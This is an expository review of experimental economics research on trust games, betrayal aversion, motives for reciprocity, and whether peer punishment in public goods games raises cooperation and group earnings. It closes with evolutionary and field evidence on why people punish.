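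People may treat the risk of relying on another person differently from the risk of a lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this with a game in *Trust, risk and betrayal*. The first mover either settles for $10 for each player or trusts the second mover, who can then give both players $15 or take $22 and leave the first mover with $8.

The researchers asked first movers what share of second movers would have to be trustworthy before they would take the risk, rather than just whether they would trust. Second movers made their choices at the same time, so the first mover's answer could not affect them. If the actual share was at least as high as the first mover required, the partner's choice decided the payoffs. Otherwise, both players received $10. First movers had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too high a share could only make them miss a gamble they wanted to take.

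A first mover who cared only about average earnings would accept any share *p* for which

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10,

which means a share of at least two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. The actual share of trustworthy second movers was also 29 per cent (9 of 31).

Two other groups faced the same payoffs, but a lottery decided the outcome. In one group, the lottery affected only the person who chose. In the other, it also paid a passive partner what the second mover would have received, including $22 when the person who chose got $8. On average, the groups required the following chances of the good outcome before they would take the risk.

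| What decides the outcome | Average required chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| Lottery, no partner | 37% |
| Lottery, passive partner | 32% |
| The other person's choice | 54% |

People asked for better odds when another person made the choice. A dislike of risk cannot explain this, because the lotteries were just as risky. A dislike of earning less than the partner cannot explain it either, because the passive partner would also receive $22. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people suffer an additional loss when someone betrays them, and they call the wish to avoid this loss betrayal aversion. For a person who values every dollar equally, requiring a 54 per cent chance would mean that being betrayed and left with $8 feels as bad as losing a lottery and finishing with about $4.

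The groups were small, with 25 to 31 people making decisions in each. Stating a minimum probability is also harder than saying yes or no, and in each session one to three people misunderstood the task at first and had to answer further practice questions. But Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people generally required better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance.

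Generosity raises the amount sent, and betrayal aversion lowers it. A generous first mover may send more than their confidence in the other person justifies, while someone who hates being betrayed may send nothing to a partner who will probably repay them. Two people with quite different expectations of repayment can therefore send the same amount.

### Comparison with surveys

Long before the trust game, researchers measured trust by asking people whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". If this question and the game measure the same thing, people who say others can be trusted should send more money.

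*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates. Three to four weeks later, 196 of them played a game in which the sender could pass on up to $15 and the experimenter doubled the amount sent. None of ten broad questions about trust predicted how much people sent, but an index of answers to the standard trust questions correlated at 0.34 with how much people returned. One possible reason is that trustworthy people assume others are like them.

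Questions about past behaviour better predicted how much students sent. Those who often lent money or possessions to friends, or left their doors unlocked, tended to send more, with a correlation of 0.22. They also placed a higher value on an envelope containing $10, addressed to them, that an experimenter would drop in a public place. They would get the money only if a stranger returned the envelope.

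The students had met their partners before playing, and pairs with more friends in common generally showed more trust, so their choices may have reflected what they thought of one person rather than people in general. Ashraf and colleagues found a similar pattern among anonymous partners. People who said they could trust strangers, such as foreigners or fellow citizens, not to cheat them returned significantly more money but did not send significantly more.

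Kovacs and colleagues did find a correlation between answers to the standard question and the amount sent, but it was only 0.13, which means that either measure accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. This does not conflict with the earlier result, because Glaeser and colleagues had fewer than 100 senders and acknowledged that they might have missed a small correlation. A survey answer is still a poor guide to how much a person will send. The two measures may have something in common, because generosity and expected returns helped predict both.

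### Why second movers return money

A second mover may return money to repay a kindness (reciprocity) or because they would share with the other person anyway (unconditional kindness). Second movers return a larger share when they have received more. Ashraf and colleagues show that a person who simply likes equal earnings would do the same, though many researchers took this pattern as a sign of reciprocity.

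In one version of the trust game, the first mover starts with 100 units, the second mover starts with none, and any amount sent is tripled. If the first mover sends 20, they keep 80 and the second mover receives 60, so a second mover who wants equality returns nothing. If the first mover sends 50, the second mover receives 150 and returns 50, or a third, which leaves both with 100. If the first mover sends all 100, the second mover receives 300 and returns 150, or half. The share returned rises from zero to a half as the first mover sends more, even though this second mover doesn't care what the first mover intended.

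Ashraf and colleagues therefore used each person's choice in the dictator game to predict how much they would return if they wanted to divide the money in the same proportions. Once the researchers controlled for this prediction, the amount received no longer had a significant effect on the share returned. The effect remained when they used a simpler measure of kindness. The first, stricter test assumes that people want the same division of money in every game, which was true of only 53 per cent of participants.

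In the six-country study, giving in the dictator game was again the strongest predictor of returns, explaining about 10 per cent of the variation. Kovacs and colleagues also measured reciprocity by how closely a person matched others' contributions in a public goods game. People who matched more closely tended to return more, especially when the first mover had sent little. These results and the two online versions of Cox's design suggest that unconditional kindness explains much of what second movers return, but how much reciprocity adds, if anything, is uncertain.

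A third motive is guilt aversion, the wish to avoid disappointing another person's expectations. Suppose a second mover believes their partner expects $7 back. Returning only $3 would leave the partner $4 short. A second mover who would give up more than a dollar to avoid each dollar of disappointment returns the full $7. If the same person believed the partner expected nothing, they would feel no guilt about keeping everything. This dependence on what the second mover thinks the first mover expects distinguishes guilt aversion from reciprocity, which depends on how kind the first mover was.

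Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the idea in 2006 with a game in which each player had an all-or-nothing choice. In some pairs the second mover could send the first mover one message before play, and in others the first mover could send one to the second. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* reports that trust and trustworthiness rose significantly when second movers could send messages, but not when first movers could. The messages were not binding, so selfish players should have ignored them. Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a promise raises the first mover's expectations, and that the second mover keeps the promise to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing the first mover.

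But second movers might also keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever the first mover expects. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the first mover's expectations without changing the promise. If guilt is the motive, second movers should return less when they learn that the first mover expects little, even if they promised more.

*Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in which both players could exchange messages before each game. Some pairs could propose only numbers, while others could also write to each other. First movers sent more after agreeing in words than after agreeing only on numbers or not agreeing at all, and second movers came closer to returning the share their partners had suggested. Most second movers kept their commitments, even though they played each partner only once and anonymously.

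### What to call the amounts sent and returned

The amount sent is best described as how much money a person is willing to risk on a stranger. It measures trusting behaviour in the broad sense that the sender will lose money if the stranger is selfish. It does not directly measure the sender's confidence in the stranger, because generosity can raise it and fear of betrayal can lower it. Researchers can study confidence by asking participants about their expectations and paying them for accurate answers. To estimate how much of a group's sending depends on the chance of repayment, researchers can use Cox's no-return game.

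"Trustworthiness" is a more accurate name for the amount returned than "reciprocity", because reciprocity implies a motive and the amount alone cannot show one. A lender wants to know whether the borrower will repay, whether out of kindness, guilt or gratitude. Even "trustworthiness" needs care when the players have no agreement, since a second mover who returns $5 from $15 may think that this is all the partner could reasonably expect. If the two have agreed on a return of $10, returning $5 clearly breaks the agreement. But letting players make agreements also changes how much they send and return, so such a game no longer measures how people treat strangers with whom they have had no contact.

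## Does punishment by peers raise cooperation, and does it pay?

Peer punishment, in which players pay to reduce each other's earnings, lets them respond to a free rider without withholding contributions from the whole group. But a selfish player who will not meet the free rider again has no reason to pay. If all players were selfish and knew this about each other, the opportunity to punish would not change contributions.

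In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let members of four-person groups in Japan pay into a second fund, which financed a fine on whoever had contributed least to the public good. Members contributed more to the public good when they could finance a heavy fine, and those who trusted others least were especially willing to pay for one. Yamagishi's replication with 48 American groups produced the same main findings. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and cooperated more when there were no fines. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid towards fines, though Yamagishi had expected them to.

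In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let players fine each other in a common-pool resource game, in which eight players tend to ruin their own returns by investing too much. After ten rounds without fines, each player could pay a fee at the end of a round to fine anyone in the group. The screen listed every player's investment beside an identifying number, so heavy investors were easy to spot. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports what share of the maximum possible gain from the resource the groups achieved when players had large endowments.

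| Rules | Gain before fees and fines | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players mostly fined the heaviest investors, and overuse of the resource fell. But groups that could not talk fined each other so often that they ended up with less than half of what they had earned before. Fines lowered the final gain by 12 percentage points when players could not talk, and raised it by 12 points when they had talked once. Groups that voted for fines rarely needed them, and only 4 per cent of their decisions broke the agreement. But these groups had chosen the fines themselves, so they may have been more cooperative from the start.

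Players in this experiment also had selfish reasons to punish. They stayed in the same group for an unknown number of rounds and could recognise each other by player number, so fining a heavy investor could raise the punisher's own earnings in later rounds.

### The Zurich experiment

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to remove such reasons. In early 1996 they recruited 112 University of Zurich students from many fields other than economics. They sent the invitations to private addresses to reduce the chance that participants would know each other. Seventy-two students played under stranger matching and 40 under partner matching, in groups of four with 20 tokens per player. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied by session. Participants learned about the second set of rounds only after finishing the first.

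In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then give up to ten points to each of the others. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings from that round by 10 per cent, but not below zero. The first two points for a given player cost the punisher 1 token each, the next two cost 2 each, and so on up to 5 each for the last two, so the full ten cost 30 tokens. Players learned how many points they had received but not who had given them.

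| | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Partners, no punishment | Partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Average contribution, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Players who gave nothing in the last round | 75% | 8% | 53% | 0% |

Without punishment, contributions fell, as they usually do. With punishment, they held steady or rose among strangers and climbed almost to the maximum among partners, 82.5 per cent of whom gave all 20 tokens in the last round. In one partner group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Punishment worked less well in two of the ten partner groups, which finished with averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens, while the other eight finished above 19.

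Strangers never settled on a common contribution. In their last round with punishment, contributions ranged widely, and only 14 per cent of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. Partners had ten rounds together to learn what their group expected, whereas strangers had to guess again in every round.

When a session switched to the version with punishment, contributions jumped in the first round, before anyone had assigned a punishment point, so punishment itself could not have caused the jump. Contributions dropped immediately when a session switched the other way. Players evidently expected free riding to provoke punishment and adjusted in advance.

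Players who could punish saw what each person gave, while players who could not punish saw only the group's total contribution, so the extra information might have affected behaviour. Fehr and Gächter checked this in two additional sessions, where players saw individual contributions but could not punish. These players contributed the same amounts as those who saw only totals.

### How punishment removes the gain from free riding

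A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, and the contributors earn 24 each. If each contributor pays 2 tokens to assign 2 points, the free rider receives 6 points and loses 60 per cent of the 44 tokens. That leaves 17.6 tokens, far less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. One point from each contributor, at a cost of 1 token each, would be enough to make free riding earn less than contributing, because it would leave the free rider with 30.8 tokens.

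Any one of the contributors could earn more by leaving the punishment to the other two. The four points those two assign would still reduce the free rider's earnings to 26.4 tokens, and the contributor who assigned none would keep 24 tokens instead of 22. The deterrent therefore depends on enough people punishing, rather than becoming second-order free riders who leave it to others.

Many did resist it. Among partners, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to cut a free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14. In Fehr and Gächter's statistical analysis, each token below the others' average added about 0.42 points among partners and 0.24 among strangers.

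These figures give a rough estimate of whether punishment made withholding unprofitable. A player gains 0.6 tokens by withholding one. Before deductions for punishment, the average partner earned about 30 tokens a round and the average stranger about 27. At those earnings, the extra punishment points for withholding a token cost a partner about 1.3 tokens and a stranger about 0.65. Withholding therefore clearly lost tokens for partners but nearly broke even for strangers, which may help explain why strangers contributed less.

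Punished players usually gave more afterwards. Among partners who had contributed less than 20 tokens and received punishment points, 89 per cent raised their contribution in the next round, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens. Because the strangers were in different groups by then, their higher contributions benefited a group other than that of the player who had paid to punish them.

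Fehr and Gächter also tested whether strangers punished free riders because of the slim chance of meeting them again once they had reformed. Another 48 students played six rounds with punishment and six without under perfect-stranger matching, knowing that they would never meet a groupmate again. Their contributions and punishment closely resembled those of ordinary strangers, and they continued to punish in the last round, so they must have had some motive other than future earnings.

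Fehr and Gächter published a larger experiment with the same kind of matching in 2002. The price of punishment was simpler. Each unit of money a player spent took 3 units from the person punished, as described in Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Contributions again rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. Many later experiments adopted the one-for-three price, which makes it easy for players to see what a punishment will do.

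### What punishment costs the group

Higher contributions do not always leave the group better off, because the tokens that punishers spend and the tokens they take from others are both lost. In the example with a lone free rider, the group earns 116 tokens if nobody punishes, compared with 128 under full cooperation. If each contributor assigns the free rider 2 points, the free rider keeps 17.6 tokens and the contributors keep 22 each. The group's total is then 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

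Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on what would have happened without the punishment. Suppose the free rider contributes fully from then on. If the others would have kept contributing anyway, the group gains 12 tokens a round and needs three rounds to recover the 32.4 tokens it lost. If the others would have stopped contributing in disgust, full cooperation earns the group 48 more tokens a round, enough to recover the loss in one round.

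In round one, the Zurich groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than those without it. Partners with punishment moved ahead in round four, and strangers only in the last two rounds, as contributions kept falling in groups without punishment. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20 per cent among partners and 10 per cent among strangers.

These gains are much smaller than the rise in contributions would suggest. If punishment had cost nothing, the last-round contributions would have put partners about 41 per cent ahead and strangers about 29 per cent ahead. Punishment was therefore still using up about half of the benefit among partners and two thirds among strangers. Fehr and Gächter also found that habitual free riders, who had given nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment, earned less with punishment, by 16 per cent among partners and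 24 per cent among strangers.

### Ten rounds and fifty rounds

If groups punish heavily only until members learn to contribute, ten-round experiments may end before the gains from cooperation exceed the cost of punishment. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). They formed fixed groups of three, gave each player 20 tokens per round, and compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, each with and without punishment.

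Punishment increased contributions in both the shorter and the longer game, but it made groups richer only in the longer one. Once cooperation was established, members rarely needed to punish, and the savings accumulated over the remaining rounds. Reason magazine quotes the researchers as concluding that, in the long run, "the costs of punishment become negligible". Individuals also ended up better off.

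Cooperation weakened as the final round approached. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that some players then tried free riding, while others punished knowing that nobody could respond later. Gächter argued that real relationships rarely have a fixed last day. That is a fair reason to apply the result to lasting groups, but it also means that the result is little evidence about temporary ones.

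Cooperation is also easy to enforce in a group of three, since each member has only two others to watch. And players in the standard game have few ways to strike back at those who punish them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that in recent evolutionary models, peer punishment is less likely to increase group earnings when players can punish in a wider variety of ways, even in the long run. So punishment can pay for itself over fifty rounds, but this may also depend on the small group and the limited ways to retaliate.

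### Varying fourteen features at once

By the 2020s, researchers had identified many conditions that might determine whether punishment pays, but they knew little about which mattered most. Most experiments had changed one feature at a time, and they differed from each other in too many ways to compare directly.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game in a single project. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, with an MPCR between 0.06 and 0.7. Players could contribute any amount in some games but had to give all or nothing in others. Their money started in their own accounts or in the public fund. Games also differed in whether players could chat, see each other's earnings, find out who had punished or rewarded them, and know how many rounds remained. The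 other five features were whether players could punish, whether they could reward, how much they had to spend to do either, and how much a punishment took away or a reward added.

The researchers recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The first wave covered 320 versions, spread evenly over the possible combinations, and most groups played a version that no other group did. The second wave covered 40 new versions, which the researchers chose at random and ran 8 to 12 times each. They used the first wave to find patterns and the second to check whether those patterns held in new games. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, with the same main figures.

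To compare games with different stakes, the researchers used a measure called normalized efficiency:

(group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

A group scores 0 if it earns the same as a group of complete free riders and 1 if it earns the same as a group of full contributors. Nobody punishes or rewards in either benchmark group. In the four-player example, the group that tolerates its free rider scores (116 − 80)/(128 − 80) = 0.75, while the group that punishes scores 0.08 in that round. A score can fall below 0 if players punish without contributing much, and rise above 1 if they cooperate and also reward each other.

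In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a game without punishment or rewards, normalized efficiency is the share of money that the group contributes, so contributions of 80 per cent should have produced a score of about 0.80. The shortfall of about 0.17 suggests that punishment used up more than twice what it added through higher contributions.

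The result was milder in the second wave, where contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The drop in efficiency narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that punishment did not increase average earnings than that it reduced them.

Punishment also had less room to help here than in Zurich, where contributions without it averaged 38 per cent among partners and 19 per cent among strangers. Many of the online groups could chat, and many started with their money already in the fund. The average effect depends on this mixture of games, and a mixture with fewer groups that were cooperative to begin with might have produced a gain.

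### When punishment pays

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. The researchers sorted the first wave into 20 clusters of similar versions. Across these clusters, the effect ranged from a 44 per cent loss of efficiency (from 0.78 to 0.44) to a 43 per cent gain (from 0.56 to 0.80). Many groups played each version in the second wave, so clustering was unnecessary. The effect there ranged from a 44 per cent loss (from 0.72 to 0.40) to a 29 per cent gain (from 0.63 to 0.81).

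These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between games explain 34 to 37 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and chance explains the rest. Those real differences are still too large for any single experiment to settle whether punishment pays.

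To find out which features matter, the researchers trained statistical models on the first wave and used them to predict how efficient groups in the second wave would be with punishment. Each model's inputs were the features of a game and how efficient groups had been in the matching game without punishment. The researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the best model's predictions became.

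| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Positive |
| Money starts in the fund | 18% | Positive if players can withdraw part of it, negative if they must withdraw all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Positive only if players can chat |
| Players can reward | 4.6% | Positive |
| Strength of punishment relative to its cost | Close to 0 | No reliable effect |

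Communication mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect from each other, which makes punishment less arbitrary and less likely to provoke revenge. Players can also coordinate, so that three people do not all punish an offence that deserves one small fine. The experiment did not test these explanations directly.

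The size of the figure also needs some caution, because the models predicted efficiency with punishment rather than the difference that punishment made. In the first wave, the matching game without punishment was usually a single game with one group, which gives only a rough idea of how well such groups cooperate, so some of the weight on communication may reflect its general benefit to cooperation. But Ostrom and her colleagues had found the same pattern decades earlier in a different game, where fines reduced earnings in silent groups and increased them in groups that had talked.

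In the online games, more rounds helped only when players could chat, whereas Gächter, Renner and Sefton had earlier found that more rounds made punishment profitable for players who could not talk. Both results may be right, because none of the online games lasted more than 30 rounds and their groups were often much larger than the earlier study's groups of three. In a group of 15 silent strangers, members may never agree on a standard, so the heavy punishment of the early rounds may continue. More rounds also helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Seeing that those who did not punish earned more may have discouraged others from paying to punish, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

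The effect of where the money started also depended on the game's other rules. Players who could withdraw any amount from the fund did better with punishment than players who had to pay in, even though the payoffs were identical. When players had to withdraw everything or nothing, they did worse than those who paid in. Making earnings visible reduced the benefit and increased the harm. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) calls the importance of where the money starts notable because researchers had paid it little attention.

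Knowing the strength of punishment, by contrast, barely improved the predictions, although it is among the features that researchers have studied most. A coin spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 coins from the target. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion gives a reason to expect a large effect. In their theory, a lone punisher in a group of four will never act if taking away a coin costs a third of a coin or more.

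Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting in which people punish may matter more than the strength of the punishment, or that the model may have learned accidental patterns about strength in the first wave that did not carry over to the second. The effects of strength could also cancel out, since a stronger punishment deters more free riding but destroys more money each time someone uses it. The model's small weight on strength therefore does not show that groups could weaken their punishments without consequence.

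### Why experts could not predict the results

The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast efficiency in the second wave. Six of the academics had published on public goods games, and the members of the public could earn bonuses for accuracy. The best model had 53 per cent less squared error than a forecast that used the first wave's average for every game. The academics' average forecast improved on that baseline by 2 per cent and the public's by 5 per cent. None of the 553 people did better than the model.

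Alsobay and colleagues argue that experts know which features matter but not how they combine. This is plausible, because a person would have to judge how chat, game length and a dozen other features interact in an unfamiliar game. But the model had an advantage, because it had learned from hundreds of games played by similar people on the same website. Most of the academics were general social scientists. The second wave also had only 20 pairs of games to predict, so few that the difference in accuracy between the model and the academics' average forecast was not quite statistically significant. A fairer test of expertise would be to show specialists the first wave's results before asking them to predict the second.

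The model's success is also limited to games like those it was trained on. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that these games differ greatly from settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers considering a penalty to test it with this kind of experiment in the setting where they intend to use it.

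## Why do people pay to punish, and when does punishment misfire?

Punishing a free rider is itself a public good, so a selfish contributor would leave it to somebody else. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but each member would again prefer that others pay the cost.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports an experiment in which people inclined to free ride on the fund punished those who contributed less than themselves about as much as conditional cooperators did. Those inclined to free ride also contributed more when they faced punishment. Willingness to punish therefore needs a separate explanation from willingness to contribute.

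### What punishers want

Fehr and Gächter proposed that anger leads people to punish free riders. In their 2002 experiment, participants who were asked to imagine meeting a free rider from their group reported strong anger. This doesn't establish anger as the motive, because people who punish because they dislike earning less than a free rider, or want to teach the free rider a lesson, may be angry too. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser ran a more direct test in 2005 with the ultimatum game. They let some people send a written message with their answer to an offer, and those people rejected very unequal offers less often. A message changes nobody's earnings, so a dislike of inequality can't explain the difference. However, some of those who wrote messages may have wanted to reform the other player rather than to vent.

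Punishment usually both harms the target and sends a message, so a wish to deter is hard to separate from a wish to hurt (*The value of vengeance and the demand for deterrence*, 2014). Some people punish even when the target will never find out, which cannot deter anyone. Others may be protecting themselves. Krasnow et al. (2016) studied people who could punish someone for mistreating a third party. Participants with no information about how that person would treat them inferred that they would be mistreated too, and these inferences predicted whether they punished. When participants had such information, their punishment depended on that instead.

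Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, compared several motives using six one-shot games and 2,010 people from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States. In five games, another player either took £0.20 from the participant or did nothing. In the sixth, the victim was a third player. The participant could usually pay £0.10 to remove £0.30 from the player who might steal. Participants made twelve decisions in advance, choosing for each game what to do if that player stole and what to do if they didn't.

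The games differed in ways that matter to only some motives, so each motive implies a different pattern of decisions. In one game, the participant started with £0.70 and the other player with £0.10, so the other player was still poorer after stealing. In another, the other player started with £0.50 and ended up richer than the participant by stealing. In a third, a computer decided whether the theft took place. In a fourth, spending £0.10 on punishment removed only £0.10 from the other player, so punishing could not change the gap between the players.

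| Motive | When a person with this motive punishes | Share who fitted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Equality for all | When it makes everyone's earnings more equal | 6.8% |
| Not falling behind | When a thief ends up richer than the participant | 6.4% |
| Enforcing a norm | When anyone chooses to steal | 1.2% |
| Deterrence | When someone chooses to steal from the participant | 0.7% |
| Revenge | When someone takes the participant's money, even if a computer chose it | 0.5% |
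| Competition | Whenever it improves the participant's relative position | 0.2% |
| Getting ahead | When it turns equal earnings into a lead | 0.1% |
| Harming the innocent | Only when the other player did not steal | 0% |
| (Never punishes) | Never | 43.4% |
| (No exact fit) | | 40.6% |

Of the 321 people who punished in one of the predicted patterns, 265 did so only when a theft had left somebody ahead. This supports the dislike of inequality central to Fehr and Schmidt's theory. But one-shot games may understate deterrence as a motive, because there is no later theft to prevent. Only 62 per cent of participants believed their decisions affected real people. Many also punished only the thief who robbed a third player. That theft created the largest gap, £0.40, so these participants may have been defending either the victim or equality. When Claessens and colleagues added this pattern to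 their statistical model, the estimated share of people who wanted equality for all fell.

Few participants were consistently motivated by spite, the wish to see others do worse. Participants often punished players who had stolen nothing, but nobody punished those players exclusively. Only four people punished whenever it would improve their relative position.

The games were anonymous, which rules out a concern for reputation. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* tested that motive by paying people to punish. A bonus should make punishing more attractive to someone who is angry, wants to deter unfair behavior or dislikes inequality. Yet when participants could punish a stranger for making an unfair offer to someone else, a bonus cut their willingness to punish nearly in half. In hypothetical cases, people also thought worse of punishers who accepted payment. Willingness recovered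 when the payment was large enough, or when participants learned that paid punishment would still make them look moral. A bonus may also make punishers think less of themselves, which matters even when they are anonymous.

People who punish in the public goods game may want compensation, but the tokens they take from a free rider vanish instead of going to the other players. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society*, published in 2026, reports four experiments with 600 Americans and 74 Mentawai, members of an Indonesian society of small-scale farmers with no central political authority. Participants wanted offenders to repay victims with the same kind of thing they had lost, and to suffer more when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. A wish to deter does not easily explain this, since the offender's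 temptation was the same. But participants also demanded a penalty on top of repayment, and a higher one for repeat and deliberate offences, as deterrence would require. Compensation and deterrence seem to be parts of one judgement about what an offender owes. If so, people in the standard game may be using fines as a poor substitute for compensation.

### Strong reciprocity and its critics

These motives explain what a punisher feels or wants, but not why evolution would produce people who give up resources to punish others. Some researchers believe humans have a trait they call strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when they can gain nothing by it. Natural selection should work against such a trait, because second-order free riders get the same benefits while giving up less.

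In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed a solution based on competition between groups. Cooperative groups tend to win, and their customs spread. Such models face a difficulty, because defectors do better than cooperators inside every group. But the cost of punishing, unlike the cost of contributing, falls as defectors become rarer. Suppose that contributing costs 1 unit and punishing a defector costs 0.2. A contributor is 1 unit worse off than a defector, however many defectors there are. A punisher loses another 10 units in a group with 50 defectors, but only 0.2 in a group with one. Once punishment has made defection rare, punishers are barely worse off than other contributors, and even weak competition between groups can preserve them.

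That leaves the problem of how punishment gets started when defectors are common and punishing them greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, note that people often gang up on free riders. In their 2010 model, individuals first signal that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others are willing too. This keeps lone punishers out of a fight they can't win and lets larger groups share the loss.

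If punishment evolved through competition between groups, the presence of a rival group should make people more willing to punish defectors but no more willing to punish cooperators. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found this pattern in prisoner's dilemmas with several players. The result fits the theory, but people could also have learned from sport or work that slackers hurt a team more when it has a rival.

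Critics think that people in the laboratory follow habits formed over a life of repeated dealings. Our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by cooperating with someone they will never meet again, and 20 units in lost cooperation by cheating someone they will. It is then better to treat a stranger as a future partner if the chance of meeting again is above about 5 per cent. On this view, a student who punishes an anonymous free rider is following an instinct that was useful in the past, much as a person may flinch at a film.

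People do respond to the chance of meeting again, since Fehr and Gächter's partners contributed far more under threat of punishment than their strangers did. But this does not show that people can suppress the instinct completely when the chance is zero. Punishment also does not necessarily need competition between groups to evolve. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated people who punished only some of the time and free riders who could respond by starting to cooperate. Individual advantage was then enough for punishment to evolve.

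### Evidence from the field

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the experiments show only what people do when an experimenter gives them a way to punish. He found little evidence in accounts of small societies that individuals make substantial sacrifices to punish free riders. People gossip, mock offenders or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice, and they usually act together when they do something more drastic.

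In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, Singh and Garfield examined 444 offences and found no case in which an uninvolved person directly punished the offender. Most victims and other aggrieved people demanded payment, and nearly 20 per cent of offences led to no payment. Among the Kiowa, another small-scale society, third parties punished in 6.6 per cent of offences. But in a public goods game every contributor is a victim of the free rider, so the lack of punishment by outsiders is only indirect evidence about punishment by group members.

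Defenders of strong reciprocity reply that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. In Zurich, too, contributions jumped before anyone had punished. Critics object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders could cite both frequent and rare punishment as evidence for it. The Mentawai record is useful here because it consists of offences that did occur. Deterrence can explain why offences are rare, but not why outsiders fail to punish them when they happen.

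Costly punishment also occurs in the field. Among the Turkana, East African herders without central leaders, a man who acts like a coward in combat may be beaten by men of his age group, including some he did not harm. But the community first discusses whether he has done wrong. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the community appoints someone to carry out the punishment and others to protect that person from revenge. These cases show that people bear real costs to punish, as defenders claim, but they resemble the coordinated punishment of the 2010 model more than they resemble a lone student assigning points.

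### Repeated dealings and competing groups

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, tested whether either side's mechanism could have produced people who cooperate in one-shot dealings. They simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. Members played in pairs. The first player could give the second any part of an endowment, the second could respond in the same way, and both gifts doubled in value. Each player inherited the size of its first gift and a rule for responding to its partner's last gift.

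Repeated dealings alone did not sustain cooperation. At first, generous players who answered each gift with a larger one took over. Once everyone gave the maximum, players' responses to low gifts no longer mattered, so chance changes in those responses accumulated. This made the population vulnerable to what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, answering small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. For example, a player with an endowment of 10 might return 3 for a gift of 1 but 7 for a gift of 9. Such players undermined full cooperation and were then replaced by players who always gave less than they received. Earlier models had missed this because they did not allow ambiguous rules.

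Competition between groups also usually failed on its own. Migration made the groups similar, cooperative groups often ended up competing with their own equally cooperative offshoots, and the richer group did not always win. But the two mechanisms often succeeded together. Repeated dealings made cooperation profitable within groups, and competition removed groups where cooperation had begun to decay. The simulated players then evolved to give generously and raise the level of giving within their own group, but to give little and lower the level with outsiders.

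Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and remember no hostilities with each other. Players received 5 kina each, about half of a good day's wage for a labourer, and played the game once and anonymously, knowing only which group their partner came from. The 73 first movers gave more to members of their own group. The 70 second movers tended to give more than they had received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other.

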